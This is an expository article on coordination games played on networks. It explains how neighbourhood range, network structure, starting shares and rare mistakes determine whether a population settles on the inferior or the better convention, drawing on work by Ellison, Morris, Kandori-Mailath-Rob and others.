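# Can Players in Networked Coordination Games Settle on an Inferior Strategy? The Role of Neighbourhood Range

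## The games, the networks and three senses of settling on a worse option

In a coordination game, each participant does best by doing what the others do. Driving is the usual example. Left and right work equally well, as long as everyone drives on the same side. Philosophers call such regularities social conventions, and David Lewis gave the best-known analysis of them in 1969. Conventions can arise and persist without any meeting or agreement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), which leaves open how a group comes to have one convention rather than another.

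The options in a coordination game are often not equally good. Colleagues who exchange documents need compatible software, and an office may keep using a program that everyone there likes less than its rival, because anyone who switches alone can no longer share files. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010), a survey of the economic theory, uses the choice of a text editor to illustrate that people care more about which program their co-workers use than about each program's share of the whole market. So who interacts with whom may affect which option a population ends up on. Economists began studying whether it does, and in which direction, in the early 1990s, and physicists and experimenters later joined them.

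### Two payoff tables

Two players each choose between a safe option and a better one, without knowing what the other will do. The table below shows one player's earnings, and the other player faces the same table.

| Conflict game | Partner plays safe | Partner plays better |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays safe | 80 | 60 |
| Player plays better | 10 | 90 |

Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2000), in *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, used these payoffs in a laboratory experiment. Both players choosing safe is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by switching alone. A player who switched would drop from 80 to 10. Both players choosing better is also a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switched alone would drop from 90 to 60. Weidenholzer notes that because switching alone brings a definite loss in both cases, none of the standard refinements of Nash equilibrium can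 rule out either one. Classical game theory therefore does not predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between such equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives everyone at least as much as any other equilibrium does, and someone more. Here, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is for both players to choose better, which gives each of them 90 instead of the 80 they get when both play safe. Risk dominance takes into account uncertainty about the partner. If a player has no idea what the partner will do and gives each option a probability of one half, playing safe earns (80 + 60)/2 = 70 on average and playing better earns (10 + 90)/2 = 50, so safe is the risk-dominant option. The game is called a "conflict game" because the two criteria favour different options. The safe option is also the "inferior"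 one, which means only that it pays less when everybody plays it.

The same reckoning works for any mixture of partners. Call the people with whom a player interacts the player's neighbours, and let x be the share of them who play safe. Then:

- playing safe earns 80x + 60(1 − x) = 60 + 20x on average;
- playing better earns 10x + 90(1 − x) = 90 − 80x on average.

The two payoffs are equal when 100x = 30, that is, at x = 0.3. Safe has the higher payoff above that point, and better has the higher payoff below it. An option's critical share is the share of neighbours who must play it before it is the best response. In the conflict game this is 0.3 for safe and 0.7 for better, so a player will stay with safe even when a clear majority of neighbours, up to 70 per cent, have switched to better.

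Now change the payoffs so that nothing protects a player who fails to match.

| Upgrade game | Partner plays new | Partner plays old |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays new | 2 | 0 |
| Player plays old | 0 | 1 |

If a share x of the neighbours play new, new earns 2x and old earns 1 − x, so the two are equal at x = 1/3. The critical share is one third for the new option and two thirds for the old. Against a partner equally likely to play either option, new earns 1 on average and old earns 0.5, so the better option is now also the risk-dominant one. A population can still get stuck, because someone who adopts the new option while everybody else keeps the old one drops from 1 to 0. The only obstacle is that the others have not switched yet. The conflict game adds a second obstacle, because the better option earns less than the other even when half the neighbours play it.

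The everyday meaning of "safe" fits the conflict game but can mislead in other games. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) contrasts the payoff-dominant equilibrium with the maximin one, which gives the best protection against the worst a partner might do. In the conflict game, maximin and risk dominance both favour playing safe, where the worst result is 60, compared with 10 for playing better. In the upgrade game, the worst result is 0 for either option, so maximin cannot separate them, yet the new option is clearly risk-dominant.

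Under a threshold rule, people take up an option once enough of their neighbours have it. Dall'Asta (2021), in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, formulates the whole problem this way and lets the threshold vary from person to person. In the conflict and upgrade games everyone has the same threshold, but the number of neighbours needed to meet it has to be rounded to a whole number, and the effect of rounding is considerable when people have few neighbours. The table shows how many neighbours must play an option before it becomes the best response.

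| Number of neighbours | Safe (conflict) | Better (conflict) | New (upgrade) | Old (upgrade) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 23 | 7 | 17 | 8 | 16 |

With two, four or eight neighbours, the column for safe is identical to the column for new. For players who consider only which option has the higher payoff against their present neighbours, the two games are therefore the same with the labels exchanged. The games differ in how the population fares, because the option that needs fewer supporters is the inferior one in the conflict game and the better one in the upgrade game.

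### Who interacts with whom

On a network, each player uses the same option against all neighbours and earns the average payoff. The simplest network is the ring, where players sit in a circle and each has 2k neighbours, the k nearest on each side. The number k is the neighbourhood range. In a ring of 25 players, each player has two neighbours at k = 1 and interacts with everyone else at k = 12, so raising k step by step shifts the game from local to global interaction.

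Neighbourhoods on a ring overlap. At k = 1 a player does not interact with someone three places away, but a change of option can still spread from one to the other through the players in between. Berninghaus and colleagues compare rings with closed groups of three, where each player also has exactly two neighbours but changes cannot spread from one group to another. Both arrangements are "local" in the sense that each player interacts with few others. In a closed group, however, everybody interacts with everybody, so it is also a very small case of global interaction. The number of neighbours alone therefore does not show which arrangement a study is about.

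On a square lattice, each player interacts with the four players above, below, to the left and to the right. Theorists usually join opposite edges so that nobody sits on a border, which turns the lattice into a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Berninghaus and colleagues use a lattice of sixteen players. With the players numbered row by row, player 1 is in a corner, and its neighbours are players 2 and 5, who are next to it, and players 4 and 13, who are across the joined edges. Some studies extend the neighbourhood to eight players or more.

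In a random regular network everyone again has the same number of neighbours, but those neighbours are chosen at random. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, compare such networks with lattices. The comparison separates the effect of the number of neighbours from that of clustering, the extent to which a player's neighbours are also neighbours of one another. If everyone has four neighbours, each player's neighbours form six pairs. On a ring with k = 2, three of those pairs are neighbours themselves. On the sixteen-player lattice none are, and in a large random regular network hardly any are. An effect that appears on the ring but not on the random network therefore cannot come from the number of neighbours alone.

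In a complete population everyone interacts with everyone else, which is what most of the theory means by "global interaction". Weidenholzer points out that the usual formula can also describe a setting in which each player meets one partner drawn at random and learns who it is only after choosing. Expected payoffs are the same in both settings, but the payoffs players receive differ. If half the others play safe in the conflict game, a player who chooses the better option earns 50 every round in a complete population, but either 10 or 90 in each round under random pairing. This difference wouldn't change the choice of someone who calculates expected payoffs, but it might change the choice of someone who copies whoever did well last round, so random pairing needs separate treatment.

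### How players revise their choices

Two revision rules cover most of the literature. Under best response, a player chooses the option with the highest payoff against the neighbours' current choices, without forecasting their next ones. Under imitation, a player copies the option of someone seen to earn more. In one common version, the player copies the highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than the player did.

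To play a best response, a player must know the payoff table and the neighbours' choices. An imitator does not need the table but must see what other players earn, which requires a second distance on the ring, the information range m. Each player can see the choices and payoffs of players up to m places away on each side. This range can differ from k. For example, a shopkeeper may trade only with the shops next door but know how the whole street is doing.

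### Three senses of settling

A population may have settled on an option in the sense that no player has a reason to switch alone. This is a Nash equilibrium on a network, where each player's option is a best response to the neighbours' options. Berninghaus and colleagues observe that everyone playing safe and everyone playing better are both equilibria, whatever the population size or network, because a player whose neighbours all agree does best to agree with them. Such a uniform state is called a convention. (Some networks also have equilibria in which the two options coexist.) A population is in lock-in when it stays at the inferior convention although all its members would gain by moving together. If asking whether players can settle on the inferior option means only asking whether such an equilibrium exists, the answer is yes on every network, whether interaction is local or global.

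People also make mistakes, experiment, or arrive as newcomers who do not know the custom. Models represent all this by a small probability, ε, that a player departs from the revision rule. The population will then eventually leave any convention, but it may spend more time in some than in others. The long-run outcome, or stochastically stable state, is the state in which the population spends almost all its time as ε shrinks towards zero. In this sense of settling, the outcome does not depend on the starting point. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) studied a model with continuing mistakes of this kind.

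The third sense is practical and concerns where the population would be after a realistic length of time. That is twenty rounds in the experiments of Berninghaus and colleagues, and it might be several years for an office and its software. A well-defined long-run outcome can take far longer than that to arrive. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, therefore argues that a description of play over a finite period has to consider how fast the process converges as well as where.

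Papers use "long run" in different senses, so two papers can seem to disagree about it when they differ only in terminology. Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, distinguish four spans of time. In the short run, a population has hardly moved from where it began, and in the medium run it starts to respond to payoffs. In their "long run", it may reach an equilibrium, and the starting point determines which one. Only in the "ultralong run" do random shocks move it back and forth between equilibria until its starting point no longer matters. Kandori and colleagues use "long-run equilibrium" for what Binmore and Samuelson call an ultralong-run equilibrium.

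### The claim and what it leaves out

In the conflict game, a player with two neighbours prefers safe as soon as one of them plays it, whereas in a large complete population a handful of safe players hardly changes anyone's average. This makes it somewhat plausible that local interaction locks a population into the inferior option and global interaction does not. But it also suggests the opposite, because if a few people can easily sway those around them in small neighbourhoods, they should also find it easy to start a move to something better, which a crowd would ignore.

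Which intuition applies depends first on the payoffs. Anything that helps an option with a low critical share favours the inferior option in the conflict game and the better one in the upgrade game. A statement about networks is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the game, since it may hold for one game but not the other.

The revision rule also matters. Roca and colleagues give an example from a different game, the Snowdrift game, in which players do best by *not* matching. In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli simulated it on a square lattice, where each player compared earnings with one randomly chosen neighbour and sometimes copied that neighbour if it had earned more. They found less cooperation than in a well-mixed population, the physicists' term for a complete network. A year later Sysi-Aho and coworkers repeated the study on the same lattice with best response in place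 of copying, and cooperation was higher than in a well-mixed population for some payoffs and lower for others. Roca and colleagues conclude that statements about what a network promotes should be much more specific than they usually are.

Simulations often start with half the players on each option. This even split favours the risk-dominant option in both games, because half is above the critical share for safe in the conflict game (0.3) and for new in the upgrade game (one third). Starting with everyone on the inferior option and then having a few people try the other is a different test, and is closer to what most people mean by being stuck.

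Finally, whether the claim holds may depend on the time horizon. It could hold for the first twenty rounds but not for the long-run outcome, or the reverse. The long-run outcome does not depend on where the population began, so evidence about it cannot by itself show that a population will escape a bad start within anyone's lifetime.

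## Theory: exact best response and what can spread from a few players

If all players revise by best response in every round and never make mistakes, a convention lasts forever unless something outside the game disturbs it. We can therefore test a convention by having a few players switch first and seeing who follows. Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, assume that these first movers have a reason not included in the payoff table, such as a belief that the other option is better, while everyone else chooses according to the payoffs.

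### Two players against ninety-nine

Suppose that on a ring of 101 players with k = 1, everyone uses the old option of the upgrade game, and then players 50 and 51 change to the new one. Each has one neighbour on the new option and one on the old. Half is more than the critical share of one third, so both keep the new option. Players 49 and 52 face the same mixture, so they switch, and players 48 and 53 follow in the next round. The group grows by two players a round and covers the ring after 50 rounds.

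This argument, which goes back to Ellison, works for any option with a critical share below one half. That includes the safe option in the conflict game, which has a critical share of 0.3. Two adjacent players choosing the safe option convert a ring on which the other 99 choose the better option, and everyone ends up earning 80 instead of 90.

The reverse change fails. If two adjacent players try the better option on a ring of safe players, only one of each player's two neighbours also chooses it. The better option needs 70 per cent support, so both switch back in the next round. A longer stretch of players choosing the better option loses one member at each end every round. Even 99 such players eventually switch to the safe option if the remaining two players are adjacent and play safe.

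When only one player has adopted an option, whether it spreads can depend on who revises first. In *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (Blume, 1993), players revise one at a time in random order. The lone adopter gives up the option if its turn comes before either neighbour's. If a neighbour's turn comes first, the two form a pair and the option spreads, which happens with probability two-thirds on a ring. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (2026) contains a small network on which the same starting point leads to either convention, depending on the order of revisions.

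A wider neighbourhood requires a larger initial group. Weidenholzer's survey shows that at range k, any option with a critical share below one half can hold out and spread from k + 1 adjacent players, because each has k of their 2k neighbours inside the group. Fewer players are enough if the critical share is well below one half. At k = 4, a player chooses safe if at least three of their eight neighbours do, so safe can hold out and spread from four adjacent players.

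At k = 50, every player on the ring of 101 is partnered with all 100 others. A player switches to Safe when at least 30 of those partners play it, so 31 people have to play Safe before each of them has 30 partners doing the same. At exactly 30 the two payoffs tie, and ties go to the option whose spread is being examined. The table shows how many players have to switch together to bring over the rest.

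| Change of convention | Ring, k = 1 | Complete population |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict game, better to safe | 2 adjacent players | 31 |
| Conflict game, safe to better | even 99 may fail | 71 |
| Upgrade game, old to new | 2 adjacent players | 35 |
| Upgrade game, new to old | even 99 may fail | 68 |

In the conflict game, it is easy to move the ring to the inferior option and almost impossible to move it away again. In the upgrade game, the ring leaves the inferior option more easily than the complete population does.

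### The contagion threshold

A result that holds on a ring may not hold on other networks, so Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, asked the same question of networks in general. The population is infinite, each player has a limited number of neighbours, and a chain of links connects any two players. The contagion threshold of such a network is the largest critical share at which an option can spread by best response from some finite group to everyone. The timing of revisions does not affect the threshold, as long as every player gets to revise from time to time.

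On an infinite line, the threshold is one half at every range, and no network has a higher one. We can prove this upper limit by counting the links between players who have adopted an option and players who have not. If the critical share is above one half, every new adopter has more neighbours who have adopted than neighbours who have not. When that player adopts, the links to earlier adopters leave the count and the links to non-adopters enter it, so the total falls by at least one. A finite group of initial adopters starts with a finite number of these links, so the spread must end after a finite number of adoptions.

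The critical shares of a game's two options add up to one, so only the risk-dominant option can have a share below one half. The better option in the conflict game has a critical share of 0.7, so it cannot spread from a finite group to take over any infinite network. *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks* (2010) notes that risk dominance is necessary for spreading but not sufficient.

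Morris's counting argument also gives a limit on how far the better option can spread. If nobody has more than M neighbours, a starting group can convert at most M others for each of its own members. With four neighbours each, ten players playing the better option can convert at most forty others. With 100 neighbours each in a population of 101, the limit rules nothing out, and 71 players can convert the other 30.

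### Four neighbours or eight

On an endless square lattice, the threshold does depend on the range. It is set by a player just outside the straight edge of a large block of adopters. One of this player's four neighbours is in the block, or three of eight if diagonal neighbours count too. The table gives Morris's thresholds, along with the same count for wider square neighbourhoods.

| Network | Neighbours | Neighbours across a straight edge | Contagion threshold |
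|---|---|---|---|
| Line, range k | 2k | k | 1/2 |
| Plane, no diagonals | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Plane with diagonals | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |
| Plane, up to two places away | 24 | 10 | 5/12 |
| Plane, up to three places away | 48 | 21 | 7/16 |
| Linked regions of m players | m + 1 | 1 | 1/(m + 1) |

The critical share is 0.3 for safe in the conflict game and 1/3 for new in the upgrade game. Both values lie between 1/4 and 3/8, so adding the diagonals changes the outcome in both games.

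Weidenholzer uses the payoffs of the upgrade game for a case with four neighbours, in which four players in a square play new and everyone else plays old. Each member of the square earns a total of 4 from the two neighbours who also play new, and would earn 2 by going back to old. Each player next to the square earns 3 with old and would earn 2 with new. Nobody switches, so the new option never spreads beyond the four players. Larger groups do not spread much further. Blume proves that for critical shares between one quarter and one half, the adopters on a four-neighbour lattice fill out into rectangles and then stop spreading.

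When diagonal neighbours also count, a player switches to new if at least three of their eight neighbours have adopted it. A player beside a straight edge of adopters has exactly three. Suppose nine players in a three-by-three block adopt new. In the first round, the players facing the middle of each side switch. In the second, the players facing the ends of each side switch, because the first round gave them a third adopting neighbour. The four outer corners switch in the third round, completing a five-by-five square. The square keeps growing in this way, so nine initial adopters are enough to spread new through an infinite population.

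In the conflict game, safe also needs two neighbours out of four or three out of eight. With four neighbours, small blocks of safe players can persist indefinitely in a population that otherwise plays the better option. With eight, a block of nine safe players leads everyone to switch to safe, the inferior option. Moving from four to eight neighbours therefore lowers payoffs by 10 per interaction in this game, while in the other game it moves the population to the better option.

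The threshold guarantees only that some finite group is large enough. Four adopters in a square still cannot spread the option when diagonal neighbours are included, because no outsider has more than two of them as neighbours. Blume shows that if the starting group stays the same while neighbourhoods widen, the critical share at which it can spread falls towards zero. In one of Blume's examples, players interact with everyone up to five places away and the critical share is just under 0.42. A disc of 636 adopters can then spread the option across an area of any size. In a lattice of a million players, they would be less than 0.07 per cent of the population, whereas if all million players interacted with one another, the option would need about 420,000 adopters.

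Widening the neighbourhood on a plane thus allows options with higher critical shares to spread, up to the limit of one half, but it also takes more people to start the spread. When the neighbourhood includes the whole population, the required group becomes a fixed fraction of everyone, so a small group is no longer enough.

### Groups that keep an option out

Morris shows that a spread stops when it meets a sufficiently cohesive group. A group has a cohesion of, say, 75 per cent if every member has at least 75 per cent of their neighbours inside it. Easley and Kleinberg prove that if all members of a group play the old option, and the group's cohesion is greater than one minus the critical share of the new option, the new option cannot get in. The first member to switch would have adopting neighbours only outside the group, but the share of their neighbours outside is below the critical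 share, so they would not switch.

Only such groups can stop a spread. When it stops, everyone still on the old option has too few adopting neighbours to switch, so these remaining players form a group with the required cohesion. *Optimal Targeting in Super-Modular Games* (2020) uses the same condition on finite networks to identify the starting groups that convert everyone.

Easley and Kleinberg illustrate this with a network of 17 people. Matching on the new option gives a payoff of 3, matching on the old gives 2, and a mismatch gives nothing, so the new option's critical share is two fifths. Two initial adopters lead five others to switch, but the spread then stops at two groups whose members each have at least two thirds of their neighbours within their own group. It can restart in two ways. If the payoff from matching on the new option rises from 3 to 4, its critical share drops to one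 third, the figure in the upgrade game, and everyone adopts it. Or its promoters can persuade one well-placed member of the larger blocked group to switch, and the other six follow. Persuading either of two other members of that group would lead nobody else to switch.

These results assume that each person decides alone. Reich (2022), as summarised in *Network Threshold Games* (2024), lets members of a group agree to switch together. The relevant cohesion is then that of sets of groups rather than sets of individuals. A circle of friends who could never be persuaded one by one might therefore switch as a group.

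Cohesion explains the differences between networks. On a line with k = 1, the two players at the ends of any stretch have only half their neighbours inside it, so no group can keep out an option with a critical share below one half. On the four-neighbour plane, the players above a straight line form a group with a cohesion of three quarters, enough to keep out both safe and new.

The new option spreads less easily between linked regions as the regions grow. Morris arranges regions of m players in a row. Each player interacts with everyone in the same region and with one person in each of the two neighbouring regions. If a region of three has adopted the new option, each player in the next region sees one adopter among four neighbours, which is too few in either game. In regions of ten, it would be one among eleven. Having more neighbours makes spread harder here because the extra neighbours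 all belong to the player's own region, whereas on the plane extra neighbours made it easier.

### When two conventions live side by side

If a spread stops partway, both options remain in use, which Morris calls a co-existent equilibrium. This requires the players using each option to form a group cohesive enough to keep it.

In a complete population, the two options cannot coexist. With 101 players in the conflict game, each player choosing the safe option would need at least 30 partners who also choose it, and each player choosing the better option would need at least 70 who do the same. These two counts would have to total at least 100, but they always add up to 99 because players are not their own partners, so at least one player wants to switch.

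In linked regions of three, a close-knit group can easily keep its option, good or bad, after everyone around it has switched. Each of the six players in two adjacent regions has three of their four neighbours inside the pair. That 75 per cent share exceeds the two thirds needed to sustain old in the upgrade game and the 70 per cent needed to sustain better in the conflict game. The six can therefore stay on the inferior option in the upgrade game after everyone around them has left it, and keep the better option in the conflict game after everyone else has moved to safe.

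Old is harder to sustain on the four-neighbour plane. If new players surround a patch of old ones, a player at a corner of the patch has at most two neighbours inside it but needs three to keep playing old, so the patch shrinks from its corners. Old can survive on this plane only in an infinite region, such as the area around an isolated block of adopters.

Morris proves that the two options can coexist on networks where the number of people within reach grows slowly, whenever the critical share lies between the contagion threshold and one minus that threshold. On the four-neighbour plane this range runs from 1/4 to 3/4, and the critical shares of both games fall within it. If the two options are equally good, they can coexist on all such networks.

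### How fast the circle widens

"Grows slowly" means that the number of people within a given number of steps of a player rises more slowly than exponentially as the number of steps increases. Morris calls this "low neighbour growth". On a line, the count rises in proportion to the number of steps, and on a plane it rises roughly with the square of that number. In a hierarchy where everyone has three subordinates, growth is exponential because the count roughly triples with each further level. If a network has low neighbour growth, and players far from the starting group all have about the same share of their neighbours on the side nearer to that group, the contagion threshold is close to one half.

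If an option spreads quickly at first, it reaches people with few links to one another, and none of them has enough adopting neighbours to pass it on. Slow spread keeps the adopters linked. The hierarchy with three subordinates has the problem of fast spread, and its threshold is only 1/4. The threshold is also 1/4 on the four-neighbour plane, but there it is low because of the lattice's straight edges and sharp corners.

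In real acquaintance networks, the number of people within reach grows quickly with each step. Morris takes figures from Stanley Milgram's work from 1967, when the United States had about 200 million people with perhaps 500 acquaintances each. If acquaintances never overlapped, more than half the country would be within three steps of any one person. The median distance between two people was five steps in Milgram's experiment, but it would be 200,000 if everyone stood in a circle and knew only the 250 nearest people on each side.

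That need not prevent contagion, because a few long-distance ties can bring people close together without lowering the threshold much. Morris shows this by combining a line with a hierarchy. If each player has 20 neighbours on either side, one superior and two subordinates, the number of people within reach grows exponentially with the number of steps, yet the threshold is at least 20/43, or 0.47. Most of a player's neighbours are still local, so their choices largely determine which action pays more.

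Overlap between neighbours does not help an option spread in every network, however. *How Clustering Affects Epidemics in Random Networks* (2012) finds that clustering lowers the contagion threshold in random networks with a low average number of neighbours. There, an option can spread through people with so few neighbours that a single adopter is enough to convert them. In the upgrade game, these are people with three neighbours or fewer. A second adopting neighbour has no further effect on them, and a link back to people who have already adopted does not help the option spread.

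The shape of the network matters even when neither option is inferior. In *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks*, Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz (2026) study players who choose between two equally good options and can exchange messages up to a distance r. On a line, communities of 2r + 1 people can each follow a leader, and neighbours mismatch only where two communities meet. Networks that divide into such communities, with few links between them, allow almost perfect coordination. On other networks, some minimum amount of mismatch remains whatever the players do. This failure to match differs from lock-in, where everyone matches on the inferior option.

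### Where the population starts

So far, almost everyone has started on the same option. From any other start, the outcome in a complete population depends only on the share of players on each option. An even split leads everyone to the risk-dominant option, which is safe in the conflict game and new in the upgrade game. But if only 20 per cent start on new in the upgrade game, they fall short of the third needed and switch back to old. The population is then in lock-in, even though everyone interacts with everyone.

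On a network, the arrangement of starting strategies also matters. If each of 101 players on a ring with k = 1 starts on new with probability one fifth, independently of the others, the chance that at least two adjacent players both start on new is about 97 per cent. One such pair is enough to convert the ring. The ring results in the table below assume that such a pair exists.

| Starting point | Ring, k = 1 | Complete population |
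|---|---|---|
| Conflict game, half on each option | safe (inferior) | safe (inferior) |
| Conflict game, 20 per cent on safe | safe (inferior) | better |
| Conflict game, 20 per cent on better | safe (inferior) | safe (inferior) |
| Upgrade game, half on each option | new (better) | new (better) |
| Upgrade game, 20 per cent on new | new (better) | old (inferior) |

The range of interaction affects where the population settles in only two of the five rows, the second and the last. In both, the risk-dominant option starts with too little support to win in the population as a whole but enough to win somewhere on the ring. The claim that local interaction traps a population and global interaction does not is true in the second row, where the risk-dominant option is the inferior one. The reverse is true in the last row, where it is the better one.

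The ring is the most favourable case for a small minority. In linked regions of three, a random start with 20 per cent on new leaves about a quarter of all adjacent pairs of regions entirely on old (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26), and those people never switch. On the four-neighbour plane, scattered adopters can spread new even where a single block cannot. A player between two blocks may have one adopting neighbour in each, so nearby blocks merge. Morris cites a result by In Ho Lee and Ákos Valentinyi suggesting that on a large enough plane the risk-dominant option always takes over from a random start, however small its initial share.

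The starting share also matters on random networks. On networks where everyone has the same number of randomly chosen neighbours, Dall'Asta finds that a low initial share leads to equilibria with few adopters, and that the final share rises with the initial one. Chellig, Durbac and Fountoulakis (2020), in *Best response dynamics on random graphs*, start with a random half of the players on each option. They prove that in games with unequal critical shares, like the two here, everyone chooses the same option after one round if the average number of neighbours exceeds a certain multiple of the logarithm of the population (the logarithm is about 14 for a million people). In much sparser networks, small pockets of disagreement last for ever.

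Many people care about both their own circle and the whole population. For example, someone may want software that suits close colleagues but also opens files from strangers. Blume models this by letting players respond to a weighted average of the two. A large enough block of adopters of the risk-dominant option still takes over if neighbourhoods are large enough and the population weight is below 1 − 2q, where q is the option's critical share. This limit is 0.4 in the conflict game and one third in the upgrade game. If 20 per cent of players start on the risk-dominant option, it dies out when the population weight is above 0.875 in the conflict game or five sixths in the upgrade game, even if its supporters all live together. At weights in between, the outcome can depend on where its initial supporters live.

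## Theory: best response with rare mistakes and the long-run outcome

If each player departs from best response with a small probability ε in every round, enough players will eventually err at once to move the population out of any convention. Over time, the share of rounds the population spends in each state approaches a fixed value. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, asked what happens to these shares as ε shrinks towards zero in a population where every player interacts with every other.

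### Thirty mistakes against seventy

Suppose 101 players all interact with one another and all play the better option of the conflict game. In one round, 30 of them choose safe by mistake. Each of the other 71 now has 30 safe partners out of 100, so the two options pay the same and any of them may switch. Once one switches, the remaining 70 each have 31 safe partners, so safe pays them more and they switch too. A group that switched on purpose would need 31 members for none of them to gain by switching back. Thirty mistakes are enough because players do not all revise at the same time, and the other 71 may revise before the mistaken players switch back.

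Leaving the safe convention takes 70 mistakes. Each of the 31 players still on safe then has 30 partners on safe and 70 on better, so the two options tie again.

Apart from constant factors, the chance that the population leaves the better convention in a given round is ε³⁰, the chance that 30 given players all err at once. For the safe convention, which takes 70 errors to leave, it is ε⁷⁰. In the long run the population must leave the two about equally often, because it cannot leave one twice without leaving the other in between. So the time spent at better multiplied by ε³⁰ roughly equals the time spent at safe multiplied by ε⁷⁰, and the ratio of time at safe to time at better grows like 1/ε⁴⁰. Yildiz derives the ratio this way in *Learning*, a set of lecture slides. Halving ε multiplies the ratio by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, so when mistakes are rare the population spends practically all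 its time at safe.

In general, for an option with critical share q in a complete population of N players, it takes (N − 1)q mistakes to bring the option in and (N − 1)(1 − q) to drive it out, both rounded up. The first number is smaller if q is below one half, so the risk-dominant option wins in any large complete population. In the upgrade game this is the new option, which takes 34 mistakes to bring in and 67 to drive out. If both options have the same worst payoff, as they do in that game, Mailath and colleagues find that the better option is always the long-run outcome. (Players in their original model adopt whichever option currently earns more on average, which is closer to imitation, but best response leads to the same result.)

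Peyton Young reached the same conclusion in 1993 with a different model, which Weidenholzer's survey describes. Players belong to separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, and in each round one randomly drawn player from each group plays. These players see only an incomplete sample of what happened in recent rounds and choose a best response to it. With two options, the risk-dominant convention is again the long-run outcome.

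### Radius and coradius

On a network there may be many states in which nobody wants to switch, so comparing two numbers is no longer enough. *Basins of Attraction* (Ellison, 2000) introduced two measures for such cases. The radius of a convention is the number of mistakes needed to move the population away from it, and the coradius is the number needed to reach it from the least favourable starting point. If a convention's radius is larger than its coradius, the population will spend most of its time there.

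The exact definitions, as Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, restates them, apply to any convention or set of resting states X:

- The basin of attraction of X contains every state from which the population, if nobody errs again, ends up in X for good with probability one.
- The radius R(X) is the smallest number of mistakes on any path that starts in X and leaves its basin of attraction.
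- For each state outside X, find the smallest number of mistakes on any path from there to X. The coradius CR(X) is the largest of these numbers.

Ellison's theorem is that if R(X) is greater than CR(X), every long-run outcome lies in X. In the complete population above, the safe convention has a radius of 70 and a coradius of 30, so it meets this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a convention that fails it may still be the long-run outcome.

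### The same destination on the ring

On a ring with k = 1, a single mistake can lead all players to switch to the safe option if a neighbour revises before the player who erred. The coradius of the safe convention is therefore 1.

Players can leave the safe convention only if mistakes break up every adjacent pair of safe players, because any remaining pair will keep playing safe and bring everyone else back. On a ring of 101 players, this takes 51 mistakes. The table gives the number of mistakes that can lead from one convention to the other.

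| Change of convention, 101 players | Complete population | Ring, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict game, better to safe | 30 | 1 |
| Conflict game, safe to better | 70 | 51 |
| Upgrade game, old to new | 34 | 1 |
| Upgrade game, new to old | 67 | 51 |

Ellison also proved the result for wider neighbourhoods. If k adjacent players switch to safe by mistake, the player next to them has k of 2k neighbours on safe, and half is enough to make any risk-dominant option a best response, so k mistakes can start the spread. Any k + 1 adjacent players who remain on safe will keep playing it and in time bring everybody back to it. Leaving the safe convention therefore requires at least one mistake in every stretch of k + 1 players, or N/(k + 1) mistakes in all. This always exceeds k when N is greater than (k + 1)², which is Ellison's condition.

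With 101 players, the condition holds up to k = 9. It fails by a wide margin at k = 50, since 51² is 2,601, but every player is then a neighbour of every other, and safe is the long-run outcome because it takes 30 mistakes to reach and 70 to leave. Ranges from k = 10 to k = 49 need a different argument.

On any network, moving all players from better to safe never requires more mistakes than moving them all from safe to better. The argument starts with a sequence that takes everyone from safe to better with the fewest mistakes, where players switch only in that direction. Swapping the two options throughout gives a sequence from all better to all safe. Whenever a player in the original sequence switched to better without making a mistake, at least 70 per cent of that player's neighbours were on better. In the swapped sequence, at least 70 per cent are on safe, so switching to safe is a best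 response. The swapped sequence therefore requires no more mistakes than the original.

Peski's *Generalized risk-dominance and asymmetric dynamics* (2010) uses an asymmetry of this kind to extend Ellison's result to all networks, and gives a condition under which the risk-dominant convention is the only long-run outcome. As stated in Opolot's *On the relationship between p-dominance and stochastic stability in network games*, the condition is that the option's critical share is no greater than ½(1 − 1/d), where d is the smallest odd number of neighbours that any player has. For d = 3 the limit is one third. Both games therefore meet the condition on every connected network where everyone has at least two neighbours, including the ring at every range.

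Under best response with equally likely mistakes, neighbourhood range does not change the long-run outcome. The conflict game ends at the inferior option for every k from 1 to 50, and the upgrade game ends at the better option. The claim that local interaction traps players in the long run while global interaction does not is therefore false for both games. Range does affect how many mistakes are enough to start the move to the long-run outcome. In the conflict game the number is 0.6k, rounded up, which is 1 at k = 1, 6 at k = 10 and 30 at k = 50, and it greatly affects how long the population takes to reach that outcome.

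### Lattices and stars

On a lattice where everyone has four neighbours, a block of safe players cannot spread by best response alone, but further mistakes let it grow, so safe still prevails in the long run. Suppose two diagonal neighbours err. The two players who touch both of them now have two safe neighbours out of four and may switch, which completes a square of four. The population can stay there until another mistake happens. If a player next to the square errs, the other player along that side of the square also has two safe neighbours and switches too. The block can grow like this, one mistake at a time, until it fills two rows and two columns, after which safe spreads to everyone without further mistakes.

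Ellison's modified coradius accounts for such resting places by subtracting the radius of each one from the number of mistakes on the path. Ellison compares this to a mouse evolving into a bat in two mutations, which happens much faster if a mouse with only a flap of skin can survive in the meantime. On the lattice, the modified coradius of the safe convention is at most 2. The convention's radius is at least the number of players along the lattice's shorter side, because a full row and a full column of safe players are enough to restore it, and mistakes have to break up every such cross. On a ten-by-ten lattice, the radius is therefore at least 10, compared with a modified coradius of at most 2.

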